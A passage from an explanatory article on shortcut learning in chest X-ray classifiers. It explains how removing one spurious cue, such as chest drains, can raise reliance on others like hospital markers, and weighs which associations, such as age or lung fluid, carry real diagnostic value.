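Removing the marker makes the model miss the patient at hospital A, whom it had found only because one shortcut cancelled the other. Removing the drain is enough for the model to find both patients, because the real sign then outweighs the remaining shortcut. Alavi proves that in this model the lowest total never gets worse as developers remove more shortcuts, even though some groups lose accuracy along the way.

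Real networks also relied more on the remaining shortcuts when only some were removed. On the bird photographs, a network used both the background and a watermark. Removing its reliance on the background reduced accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Removing its reliance on both raised accuracy in the worst group from 66.5% to 98.2%. In another test with eight artificial shortcuts, removing reliance on four reduced accuracy by 42 percentage points on images where only the other four were misleading. These were not medical images, but radiographs also contain several shortcuts at once. A developer who corrects for drains should therefore check hospital markers and patient groups again afterwards.

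### Cues that doctors also use

Some associations that these methods weaken are medically useful. When *RoentMod* added fluid to the lungs, radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images. Heart failure often causes both, so a model trained to treat them as unrelated would lose useful diagnostic information.

The loss matters little for chest drains, because doctors already know about treated pneumothoraces. Age is a harder case. In the earlier CheXpert example, "no finding" was more common among younger women. A network that ignored age would give a younger and an older woman with identical X-rays the same probability of being healthy, which would be too low for the younger woman and too high for the older one. Developers would have to weigh that error against the illnesses that a network using age would miss in young women.
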